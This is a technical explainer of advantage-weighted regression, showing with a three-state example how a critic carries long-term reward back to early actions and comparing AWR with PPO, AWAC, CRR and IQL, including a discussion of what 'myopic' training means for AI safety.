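# Where long-term credit assignment happens when a policy is trained by advantage-weighted regression

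## What returns, values and short-sightedness mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. The program tries actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. The reward often comes long after the action that led to it. A chess program gets its reward when the game ends, perhaps forty moves after the move that won it, and training has to make that earlier move more likely.

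Advantage-weighted regression is one method for doing this. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) builds it from two ordinary curve-fitting steps. The first fits an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. The second fits the part of the system that acts, training it to copy recorded actions, and to copy an action more strongly the better that action scored. Whether the part that acts is short-sighted, or myopic, depends on how we define the word, because the looking ahead seems to happen in the score. Defining it requires some vocabulary.

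### States, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's standard textbook sets out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as single games, which run from a starting state to an end. A policy gives the probability of each available action in each state.

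The quantity to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. With γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, and the textbook calls an agent with this setting "myopic". If actions affected only the immediate reward, a myopic agent would still get the highest return by choosing the best immediate reward at every step. It can miss the highest return when its actions also change which states come next.

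### A three-state example

A very small environment is enough to show this. It has three states, s0, s1 and s2, and every episode starts in s0.

In s0 the agent can "take", which gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, or "invest", which gives no reward and leads to s1. In s1 it can "continue", which leads to s2, or "quit", which ends the episode, and neither gives a reward. In s2 it can "continue" for a reward of 10 or "quit" for no reward, and both end the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

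Suppose also that the agent learns from a record of past episodes, and that the policy that produced them, called the behaviour policy, chose between the two actions in each state with equal probability. Out of 800 episodes, about 400 will be "take", about 200 "invest, quit" and about 100 "invest, continue, quit". Only the remaining 100 or so will reach the 10.

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward when the agent follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy. One way to estimate either is to average the recorded returns. About 400 episodes contain "invest", and 100 of those lead to a reward whose discounted value at s0 is 8.1, so the estimate of Q(s0, invest) is 100 × 8.1 / 400 = 2.025.

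Values can also be calculated without complete episodes. Since Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, the value of a state must agree with the values of the states that follow it, a condition called the Bellman equation. When each action has a single certain result, as here, the equation is Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's choices. We can therefore work backwards from s2, where the two actions are worth 10 and 0. The policy chooses between them with equal probability, so s2 is worth 5. "Continue" in s1 is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which makes s1 worth 2.25, and "invest" in s0 is worth 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.025, as before. We can also train a value estimate with the same equation, by moving the estimate for one state towards a target that includes the estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping.

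One more quantity matters. The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is in the long run than the policy's average action in that state. For the coin-tossing policy the full set of numbers is:

| State | Action | Pays now | Leads to | Q(s, a) | V(s) | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 | take | 2 | end | 2 | 2.0125 | −0.0125 |
| s0 | invest | 0 | s1 | 2.025 | 2.0125 | +0.0125 |
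| s1 | continue | 0 | s2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | +2.25 |
| s1 | quit | 0 | end | 0 | 2.25 | −2.25 |
| s2 | continue | 10 | end | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| s2 | quit | 0 | end | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Under the coin-tossing policy, "invest" has only a slightly higher value than "take" in s0, because the policy misses the reward of 10 three times out of four after investing. With a discount factor below about 0.894, "take" would have the higher value. Under a policy that always continues, "invest" is worth 8.1 and "take" is worth 2. Values are always defined for a particular policy, so the value of an early action depends on how well the agent will act later.

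With γ = 0, the action values in s0 are 2 for "take" and 0 for "invest", and their advantages are +1 and −1. The two actions in s1 are tied because neither gives an immediate reward.

### Credit, critic and actor

In one of the lucky episodes, the actions are invest, continue, continue, and the reward of 10 arrives with the last one. Working out which earlier actions were responsible for a later reward is the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. It quotes six later restatements and finds that researchers agree on the informal idea but measure credit in quite different ways. It defines credit assignment as estimating, from experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

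In the lucky episode all three actions were necessary, since changing any one of them would have lost the 10. But Pignatelli and colleagues describe an environment in which the first action alone decides whether the agent reaches the goal. After a good first action, every later action is optimal but contributes nothing, since the agent reaches the goal whatever it does. Q is high for all of these later actions, so it doesn't reveal that they contributed nothing. Their advantage is zero, because each is exactly as good as the average alternative. This is a reason to use the advantage as a measure of credit, as many methods do, although it describes average returns in the data and is not a full causal account. Pignatelli and colleagues think causal measures would be more robust but are much harder to learn.

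A value expresses a fact about the future as a number attached to the present. Once "invest" in s0 is labeled +0.0125, a learner can use that number without looking at s1 or s2.

Many systems divide this work between a critic, which is a learned estimate of future return, and an actor, which is the policy network that chooses an action in each state. In advantage-weighted regression, the critic's estimates go into the weight on each recorded action. The actor then learns by weighted imitation, using a loss (the quantity that training reduces) in which each term concerns one recorded state and action. Pignatelli and colleagues also use two functions when they formalise credit assignment, one for the policy and one for the influence of actions, and they remark that the second is usually the critic. They set aside the separate problem of structural credit assignment, which is about how much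 credit or blame each parameter inside a network deserves. Training an actor has to solve that problem too, even when the weights on the recorded actions are good.

### Three things people call myopic

The common starting point is Richard Ngo's definition of a myopic reinforcement learner as one whose training maximises only the reward in the next timestep, meaning that its discount factor, γ, is 0. The textbook and others use the term this way. For example, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for making reinforcement learning safer, equates myopic optimisation with γ = 0.

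Although the definition is precise, people use "myopic" for three different properties, and a system can have one without the others.

Being per-sample is a property of the loss. A per-sample loss is a sum of terms that each involve one state-action pair. The actor's loss in advantage-weighted regression has this form, so once the weights are given, shuffling the recorded steps of all 800 episodes would not change it. No term links "invest" in s0 to "continue" in s2. But this form does not limit what information is used to compute the weights. With γ = 0.9, the weight on "invest" reflects an advantage of +0.0125, and with γ = 0 it reflects −1, so losses of the same form push the actor in opposite directions.

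This property is easy to confuse with the others. Abram Demski admits in *IID vs Myopia* that he made a similar mistake in an earlier post, where he conflated the assumption that data come in independent samples or episodes with the idea of not looking ahead. *IID vs Myopia* reserves "absolute" myopia for a system that optimises each output for only the very next reward. It also describes looser kinds of myopia. A system with "episodic" myopia, for instance, optimises for every reward in the current episode and none beyond it. Such a system would invest in s0, because the 10 arrives before the episode ends. Demski later described "myopia" as a pointer to a cluster of ideas and thought any definition so far, including those in *IID vs Myopia*, was too hasty.

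A training signal for an action is outcome-independent if it does not depend on what happened after the agent took the action. Suppose an overseer looks at s0, judges that investing opens a promising route, and immediately gives "invest" 5 points. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of reward approval: an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be, made without drawing on direct observation of the action's consequences. When the agent is trained with γ = 0 on reward plus approval, "take" gets 2 and "invest" gets 0 + 5, so the agent learns to invest. It then works toward a reward two steps away even though its discount factor is zero.

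If the overseer instead waits until the episode is over, sees the 10, records 8.1 as the immediate reward for "invest", and trains with γ = 0 as before, the learner is still just as myopic by Ngo's definition. But its training signal now depends entirely on what happened after the action. A discount factor of zero therefore does not make a signal independent of outcomes, because the reward itself may have been calculated from them.

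The remaining property, myopic cognition, is choosing actions without reasoning about their long-term consequences. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Hubinger and a coauthor use "myopia" in this sense. They say that myopic training may produce it but does not guarantee it, and that nobody yet has a precise account of it. One of their thought experiments shows why it is hard to define. An agent can press a button that gives a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present should press. But suppose it reasons that its predecessor thinks just as it does, so that if it presses, its predecessor will have pressed too and left it with the −10. Then not pressing looks better by 9, even to an agent that puts no weight on the future.

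*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a study of language-model agents that choose step by step, uses the word in the same sense, or close to it. It defines a "myopic trap" as a first action that ranks near the top on a local, single-step score but leads to much worse long-term prospects than an available alternative. If the local score is the immediate reward, "take" in s0 is such a trap, because it scores 2 rather than 0 but makes the reward of 10 unreachable. Agents that decide greedily fall into the trap, but its definition depends only on the environment and the scoring rule, not on how the agents were trained.

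A model can reason about long-term consequences even when its training signal does not depend on them. The clearest case is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which proposes a predictor whose training never selects it for the downstream effects of its own outputs. If someone later observes those effects, they can enter a subsequent training run only as ordinary data. The predictor's design still allows it to model other agents and forecast the results of its own deployment, and users may ask it what will follow from a given action. Farquhar and colleagues make a milder version of the point with language models, which learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

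So "the actor is myopic" can refer to the form of a loss, the origin of a number, or what goes on inside a network, and writers often don't say which. In the example, a reward of 10 in s2 has to change the probability of "invest" in s0. How much of that credit assignment does the critic do, how much passes through the weight, and how much is left to the actor's own parameters? And if the actor is myopic in one of these senses, does that tell us whether it is safe? Whether training with a discount of zero makes a system any safer is itself disputed.

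## How the actor's weighted regression loss is derived and what it leaves out

In advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the actor's training maximises the average, over all recorded state-action pairs, of

exp(A(s, a)/β) · log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the actor assigns to action a in state s, and β is a positive constant. The loss is the negative of this average. Without the exponential factor, this would be ordinary imitation (behavioural cloning), which just makes the recorded actions as probable as possible.

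Peng and colleagues derive this formula from the aim of increasing the full discounted return. That aim covers the whole horizon set by γ, so if the actor's loss covers a shorter one, some step of the derivation must have shortened it.

### The gain in return as a sum of advantages

Let μ be the behaviour policy and J(π) the expected return of a policy π from the start of an episode. We want a π that makes J(π) − J(μ) large. Sham Kakade and John Langford showed in 2002 that

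J(π) − J(μ) = the expected value, when π chooses the actions, of Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)

where A is the advantage under the old policy, μ. This is the performance difference identity. The left side compares two complete policies. The right side only adds up scores for single actions.

The proof starts from the fact that the advantage of an action is, on average, r + γV(s′) − V(s). When we discount these terms and add them up along an episode, the γV(s′) from each step cancels the −V(s) from the next. This leaves the discounted rewards, whose expected value is J(π), and −V(s0), whose expected value is −J(μ).

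In the three-state example, the coin-tossing policy has an expected return of 2.0125. A policy that always invests and continues gets 8.1, a gain of 6.0875. The advantages along its path are 0.0125, 2.25 and 5, and their discounted sum is also 0.0125 + 0.9 × 2.25 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.0875.

So a sum of separate per-state terms can account for a long-term gain exactly. But almost none of the gain is credited to "invest", because its advantage is calculated as if the agent will go back to tossing coins in s1 and s2. The identity also applies beyond weighted regression. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the basis for training language models.

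### Keeping the old policy's states

We can also write the identity as a sum over states:

J(π) − J(μ) = Σₛ d_π(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A(s, a)

The factor d_π(s) is the discounted number of times that π visits s. It makes the expression hard to maximise, because every change to π also changes the visits, and measuring them requires data from π. Peng and colleagues therefore replace it with d_μ, the old policy's visits, which can be measured from the recorded data. They take this step from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which presents a method that improves a policy in limited steps.

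I think this is the only step in the derivation that could fairly be called short-sighted. The coin-tossing policy reaches s1 half the time and s2 a quarter of the time, so its discounted visits to the three states are 1, 0.45 and 0.2025. For the policy that always invests and continues, the new formula predicts a gain of 0.0125 + 0.45 × 2.25 + 0.2025 × 5 = 2.0375, a third of the true gain. The formula leaves out that investing more often takes the agent to s1 and s2 more often, where it now plays well, so it misses the extra gain from making better choices in both s0 and s1.

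The two formulas agree for very small changes. If we raise the probability of "invest" by 0.01 and change nothing else, both give a gain of 0.00025. For larger changes, Schulman and colleagues prove that the true return can fall below the prediction by at most 4εγα²/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest advantage in absolute value and α measures the largest change in action probabilities in any one state. In the example, ε = 5 and α = 0.5, so the bound allows a shortfall of 450 in a task where the best possible return is 8.1. The bound is therefore a reason to take small steps, but it is too loose to help choose their size. They also note that the penalty recommended by the theory would make the steps very small in practice.

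### Staying close to the data

The next step limits how far π can move from μ. Peng and colleagues measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖μ) = Σₐ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s))

which is zero when the two policies agree in s and grows as they separate. Ideally the limit would hold in every state. That is intractable, so they limit only the average over the old policy's states.

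A standard method, Lagrange multipliers, turns the limit into a penalty with a price β per unit of divergence. In each state we then have to maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) A(s, a) − β Σₐ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s))

over probabilities that sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives log π(a|s) = log μ(a|s) + A(s, a)/β + a constant, and therefore

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

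Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities in s sum to 1. The visit count d_μ(s) cancels because it multiplies every term in that state's equation. The solution for each state doesn't depend on what the policy does in other states, which is only possible because the previous step held the visit counts fixed.

A large β penalizes divergence heavily, so the new policy stays close to copying the data. A small β moves it towards the action with the highest advantage. In the derivation, β depends on the chosen limit on divergence, but Peng and colleagues set it to 0.05 in all their experiments. For any β, π* gives zero probability to actions that μ never takes.

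### Fitting a network to the solution

The solution π* gives separate action probabilities for each state, whereas the actor is a network whose parameters θ affect many states at once. Peng and colleagues therefore choose the θ that minimises the average of KL(π*‖π_θ) over the recorded states. The only term in this divergence that depends on θ is −Σₐ π*(a|s) log π_θ(a|s). Substituting the formula for π* and replacing the average over μ with an average over the recorded actions gives the loss from the beginning of this section, except that the loss omits the factor of 1/Z(s).

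Peng and colleagues drop Z(s) without comment. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, a successor method, justify dropping it on the grounds that Z(s) is the same for every action in a state, so leaving it out only changes how much each state counts. They also tried estimating Z(s) from ten sampled actions on three simulated tasks for a robotic hand. Compared with using that estimate, leaving Z(s) out raised the success rate from 84% to 98% at turning a pen, from 0% to 95% at opening a door, and from 0% to 54% at moving a ball. They suspect that errors in the estimate lowered the success rates, so the experiment is evidence against using a noisy Z(s) but provides little evidence about using an exact one.

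The three-state example shows how much the weights can change the emphasis on each state. The 800 episodes contain 1,400 recorded steps, with 800 in s0, 400 in s1 and 200 in s2. With β = 1 and the advantages of the coin-tossing policy, the steps in s2 carry about 85% of the total weight and those in s0 less than 5%. This doesn't matter if the actor stores separate probabilities for each state, because each state is then fitted independently. In a network with shared parameters, improving the fit in one state can worsen it in another. Here the fit suffers in s0, where the early decision is made, because the coin-tossing critic assigns such similar values to the two actions there.

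Subtracting V(s) also leaves the relative weights of actions within a state unchanged, since it multiplies all the weights there by the same number. Yet Peng and colleagues found that performance dropped noticeably without it. Subtracting V(s) presumably helps by balancing the weights across states and keeping them to a reasonable size.

Very large weights can make training unstable, so Peng and colleagues also cap them at 20. In the example, this lowers the share of s2 from 85% to 42%. But with β = 0.05, a weight reaches 20 at an advantage of just 0.15, so actions with larger advantages all get the same weight, even if some are better than others.

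### Using one return in place of an average

So far we have treated A(s, a) as known. AWR's weight instead uses R − V(s), where R is an estimate of the return based on what happened after that one recorded action. The simplest choice for R is the observed return, but Peng and colleagues get somewhat better results by blending in value estimates from later states.

A single return can be far from the average, and the exponential gives high returns disproportionately large weights. In s0, "Invest" leads to a return of 8.1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. With β = 1 and weights computed from these observed returns, the lucky episodes push its probability to 0.991. With the average return, 2.025, it would be 0.506. The actor favours the right action here, but only because the formula favours actions with a wide spread of outcomes.

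*Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov et al., 2020) gives an example where weighted regression on observed returns fails. One arm of a slot machine pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other always pays 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the first arm. The first arm's total weight is proportional to 1 + exp(1/β), against exp(0.9/β) for the second, so the regression assigns more probability to the worse arm at every value of β. An accurate Q would rank the second arm higher. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a related bias when the data come from a mixture of past policies, but report that the estimate works well in their experiments.

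### The weights are constants

To train the actor, we follow the gradient

average over recorded (s, a) of w(s, a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s), with w(s, a) = exp(A(s, a)/β)

The weight is a number that multiplies the gradient for one recorded action. The AWR pseudocode in *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) samples a state and an action, computes the weight, and then takes a gradient step on log π_θ(a|s) multiplied by that weight. No gradient passes from the actor's loss into the critic.

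Once we have the weights, we can discard the rewards and the next states as well as the order of the recorded steps. A table with columns for state, action and weight gives exactly the same full gradient. The table doesn't show that "invest" leads to s1 or that s2 gives a reward of 10, so the actor can learn from those facts only through the weights.

Because the weights are never negative, the loss also can't directly push the actor away from a bad action. It can only copy other actions in the same state more strongly. Kozakowski and colleagues prove that if every recorded state has only one recorded action, the AWR update converges to plain copying of the recorded actions whatever the weights are, so even a perfect critic wouldn't help. This condition is realistic for a robot with a camera, which will almost never see exactly the same image twice. However, a real network may still carry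 over some of what it learns between similar images.

They tested the problem on a game in which the agent flips N bits one at a time and gets +1 for turning a 0 into a 1 and −1 for the reverse. AWR's performance began to deteriorate at N = 8, and with 20 to 30 bits it struggled to flip even one zero. Their method, which samples several actions in each state and scores them all with a learned Q, still performed well at N = 30. The game gives its rewards immediately, so delayed rewards did not cause AWR's failure.

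### One loss, three critics

We can now use the same actor loss with three different critics. The data are the 800 coin-tossing episodes, β is 1, and the advantages come from the critic's values rather than from single returns. The first critic has γ = 0. The other two have γ = 0.9, but one has learned the value of the coin-tossing policy and the other has learned the value of acting optimally from then on.

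| Critic | Q(s0, take) | Q(s0, invest) | Weight on "take" | Weight on "invest" | New probability of "invest" | Expected return of the new policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.718 | 0.368 | 0.119 | 2.24 |
| Value of the coin-tossing policy | 2 | 2.025 | 0.988 | 1.013 | 0.506 | 5.04 |
| Optimal value | 2 | 8.1 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.998 | 8.08 |

The last column uses γ = 0.9 in every row and counts the changes in s1 and s2 as well as in s0. For comparison, the old policy gets 2.01.

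The actor takes the immediate reward with probability about 0.88 when γ = 0, and almost always invests when given optimal values. The loss, the recorded actions and the fitting procedure are identical in all three rows, so the difference in horizon comes entirely from the critic's numbers.

In the middle row, the actor barely changes its choice in s0, but its expected return more than doubles because it now nearly always continues in s1 and s2. If we collected new data with this policy and estimated the values again, "invest" would be worth about 8.01, and a second update would raise its probability to 0.998. The new values would include the combined value of investing and continuing, which the derivation dropped when it froze the state visits. This would take longer with AWR's actual settings, because the algorithm keeps the most recent 50,000 steps and adds only about 2,000 in each round,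 so most of its data come from older policies. Peng and colleagues found that larger stores of data can slow progress.

β matters as well, though in a different way. With the coin-tossing critic, lowering β from 1 to 0.05 raises the probability of "invest" from 0.506 to 0.622. But at no value of β does the γ = 0 critic make "invest" more likely than "take". β controls how strongly the actor follows the critic's ranking, and it can't change the ranking.

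### What other methods put in the weight

Weighted regression predates AWR, and its versions differ mainly in the weight. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression (RWR) in 2007, which used the exponential of the return as the weight and only data from the latest policy. In 2010, *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (REPS), by Peters, Mülling and Altün, derived a similar regression from a limit on how much information a policy update may lose. As Peng and colleagues describe it, the REPS weight contains a Bellman error, which is the difference between the reward plus the next state's value and the current state's value. This resembles an advantage, but the value function is linear and REPS fits it by a more complicated procedure than AWR uses.

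*Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) proposed MARWIL for cases where the learner has only recorded episodes and may not know which policy produced them. According to Nair and colleagues, MARWIL and AWR differ only in how they estimate values. AWAC then replaced the return with a learned Q for the current policy. Critic regularized regression (CRR), published at about the same time, uses an equivalent exponential weight and also has a simpler variant that copies an action only if its estimated advantage is positive.

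Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), goes furthest in separating the critic from the actor. Its critic is trained to estimate the value of the best actions in the data without using the actor, so the actor can be trained after the critic is finished. Park, Frans and colleagues call methods of this kind decoupled in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024). *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) still combines an IQL critic with the AWR policy step to train a robot.

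| Method | Weight on a recorded action | Long-run estimate in the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RWR | exp(R/β) | observed return R |
| REPS | exponential of a Bellman error | linear value function |
| MARWIL | exp((R − V)/β) | observed return, compared with a learned V |
| AWR | exp((R − V)/β) | return blended with later value estimates, compared with a learned V |
| AWAC | exp((Q − V)/β) | learned Q for the current policy |
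| CRR | exp((Q − V)/β), or 1 if Q > V and 0 otherwise | learned Q for the current policy |
| IQL | exp(β(Q − V)) | learned Q for the best recorded actions |

In IQL, β has the opposite meaning, so a larger value makes the actor greedier.

In the example, the coin-tossing critic gives "invest" an advantage of only +0.0125. Because this is positive, an actor trained with CRR's on-or-off rule copies every "invest", ignores every "take" and ends up investing with probability 1. With the exponential rule and β = 1, the same critic leads the actor to invest with probability 0.506. The function that turns the advantage into a weight therefore determines how much a small long-term difference affects the actor.

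Changing only the source of the advantage can matter a lot. Nair and colleagues describe the learned Q as the main difference between AWAC and AWR, and report that it made learning much faster and improved final performance. In one test on a simulated running robot with some prior data, AWR and MARWIL were about ten times slower than methods that learn a Q for the current policy.

### Ordinary policy gradients have the same form

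Policy gradient methods, which are much more common than weighted regression, follow an estimate of the gradient of the expected return. The usual estimate is the average over time steps of

Â(s, a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

where Â is an estimated advantage. This is again a sum of terms that each concern one state and one action, with a multiplier that contains all the information about the future.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is a widely used example. It runs the current policy for a while, computes an advantage Â for each step, and only then updates the actor, in several passes over small batches of those steps. Let ρ be the action's new probability divided by its old one. Each step's term is the smaller of ρÂ and the same product with ρ limited to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The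 objective averages these terms. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also writes PPO's objective as an average over single state-action pairs.

Like AWR, PPO uses states that the old policy visited, so the new policy should stay close to the old one for the same reason. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit on ρ and −0.39 with no limit or penalty.

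Unlike weighted regression, a policy gradient can have a negative multiplier, which makes a bad action less likely even if the data contain no alternative to it. A policy gradient also needs fresh data, whereas weighted regression can learn from old records. The two are still closely related when A/β is small, because exp(A/β) is then approximately 1 + A/β. If the actor starts out equal to the behaviour policy, it already copies the data perfectly, so the 1 contributes nothing to the gradient on average. The remaining term gives the policy gradient divided by β.

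So if a per-sample loss were enough to make an actor myopic, PPO and nearly every other method that trains an actor by gradient would produce myopic actors at any discount factor. The clearest exceptions are black-box methods such as the cross-entropy method, which score each set of policy parameters by its total return and use the scores to choose the next parameters to try, without scoring individual actions.

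## How a bootstrapped critic carries later rewards back to earlier actions

The weight on "invest" in s0 has to reflect a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later. One way to do this is to average the recorded returns after the episodes end. Most critics instead learn from single steps, using their own value estimate of the next state in place of the rewards that follow it.

### One step at a time

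Temporal-difference (TD) learning applies bootstrapping to one recorded transition at a time: a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Its update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r + γV(s′) is the target, α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and V(s′) is zero if the episode has ended. The expression in brackets is the TD error. If the critic is a neural network, gradient descent on the squared TD error, with the target treated as a constant, also moves V(s) toward the target.

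Suppose all estimates start at zero, α = 1, and V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′. In each sweep we update every action once, using the estimates from the previous sweep.

| Sweep | Q(s2, continue) | Q(s1, continue) | Q(s0, invest) | Q(s0, take) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 2 |

Each sweep carries the reward back one step, so the value of "invest" exceeds that of "take" only after the third sweep. After one or two sweeps, the values in s0 equal those of the critic with γ = 0, and an actor trained on them would learn to choose "take". A critic that hasn't finished learning can therefore have a much shorter horizon than its discount factor suggests.

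The number of sweeps depends on the update order and on α. If we update s2 first, then s1, then s0, and always use the newest estimates, one sweep is enough. But training on a large dataset usually draws transitions in random order. With α = 0.5, "invest" overtakes "take" in the fourth sweep. Many critics also compute their targets from a target network, a copy of the critic whose parameters follow the critic's slowly. This makes the targets steadier but delays the spread of new information.

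### Using more of the recorded trajectory

A reward travels faster if the target contains several recorded rewards before it switches to an estimate. The n-step return is

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1, the n-step target is the TD target from above. If n reaches the end of the episode, it is the recorded return, also called the Monte Carlo return. With n = 3, the lucky episode gives "invest" a target of 8.1 in the first sweep.

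The disadvantage is that the actions within those n steps come from the behaviour policy. If the critic assumes the best action only from the state where the recorded steps end, "invest" is worth 8.1 with n = 1, 4.05 with n = 2 and 2.025 with n = 3, because each extra recorded step adds another coin toss.

TD(λ) avoids choosing a single n by averaging over all of them:

Gₜ(λ) = (1 − λ)[Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …]

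The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and when an episode ends, the plain return gets all the remaining weight. The same quantity has a recursive form that is easier to compute, working backwards from the end:

Gₜ(λ) = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁(λ)]

Setting λ = 0 gives one-step TD and λ = 1 gives the plain return. If V already holds the correct values for the coin-tossing policy, the targets for "invest" are:

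| Episode | Frequency after "invest" | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| invest, quit | 1/2 | 2.025 | 0.10 | 0 |
| invest, continue, quit | 1/4 | 2.025 | 0.29 | 0 |
| invest, continue, continue | 1/4 | 2.025 | 7.60 | 8.1 |

Each column averages 2.025. With λ = 0, luck after s1 has no effect on the target, because V(s1) is already an average over what happens next. But if V(s1) is wrong, all three targets are wrong by the same amount. With λ = 1, the targets don't depend on an estimate, but they vary widely, and AWR's exponential weight exaggerates that variation.

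### Which future actions the critic assumes

The target also depends on which action the critic assumes in the next state. SARSA, whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, uses the action a′ that the behaviour policy took there:

L_Q = average of (r + γQ̂(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Q̂ is the target network. Minimising the squared error fits the critic to the average of its targets, so it learns the value of the behaviour policy, under which "invest" is worth 2.025.

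Training an actor once on such a critic is called one-step RL. "One-step" refers to the single policy improvement, not the length of the TD target. *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) classes AWR as one-step RL and describes methods of this kind as simple and stable but sometimes limited in final performance. The one-step label fits AWR on a fixed dataset, but when AWR keeps collecting data with its latest policy, it improves the policy many times.

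The critics of AWAC and CRR instead value the current policy, by taking a′ from the actor rather than the data. As the actor improves, the value of earlier actions rises. In the example, one actor update raises the value of "invest" to 8.01, which AWR would reach only after collecting new data. Information therefore also flows from the actor to the critic. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), for example, trains CRR's actor and critic together.

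The actor may choose an action that is not in the data. Suppose s2 had a third action that was never recorded, and the critic wrongly valued it at 20. If the target used that value, "continue" in s1 would be valued at 18 and "invest" at 16.2, and no recorded transition would correct the mistake. Standard Q-learning is especially prone to this error because it takes the maximum over all actions, which tends to select overestimates. Nair and colleagues use weighted regression to keep AWAC's actor close to the recorded actions, which reduces the risk.

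IQL removes the actor from the critic's training altogether. It learns both V and Q, using only recorded actions:

L_V = average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q̂(s, a) − V(s)

L_Q = average of (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

The term 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. The first loss therefore gives an action weight τ if its value is above V(s) and 1 − τ if its value is below. With τ = 0.9, values above V(s) count nine times as much as values below it, which pulls V(s) up towards the better actions. The V(s) that minimises this loss is the τ-expectile of the action values.

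When a state has two equally common actions, the expectile is τ times the higher value plus (1 − τ) times the lower. In the example, this makes "invest" worth 8.1τ², which is 2.025 at τ = 0.5, the same as SARSA, and 6.56 at τ = 0.9. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses τ = 0.7, which would give 3.97. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action.

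The exponent in 8.1τ² is 2 because two choices remain after "invest". Each additional choice of this kind, where the wrong action always leads to no reward, would multiply the value by τ again, so an expectile below 1 can act like an additional discount. V also underestimates the value of a good action that is rare in the data. If only one in a hundred recorded actions in s2 were "continue", V(s2) would be only about 8% of the value of continuing at τ = 0.9. A higher τ helps with both problems but makes V harder to fit. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ lowered IQL's total return by 16.2% in its tests.

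IQL needs separate V and Q functions because environments can be random. If we took an expectile of the target r + γQ̂(s′, a′), an action could score well just because it once led to a good state by chance. The squared error in L_Q averages over the possible next states, so the expectile in L_V favours good actions rather than lucky outcomes. IQL also trains two Q-functions and uses the smaller value to reduce overestimation.

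### Joining pieces of different trajectories

Bootstrapping can also find a route that no recorded episode followed from start to finish. Suppose we delete the 100 lucky episodes and add 100 short recordings in which the agent starts in s2, chooses "continue" and receives 10. Every recorded episode that contains "invest" now has a return of zero. But some of them pass through s2, and the new recordings show that s2 can lead to 10.

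| Critic | Q(s0, invest), original data | Q(s0, invest), separated data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of recorded returns | 2.025 | 0 |
| SARSA | 2.025 | 1.35 |
| IQL, τ = 0.9 | 6.56 | 5.96 |
| Best recorded action | 8.1 | 8.1 |

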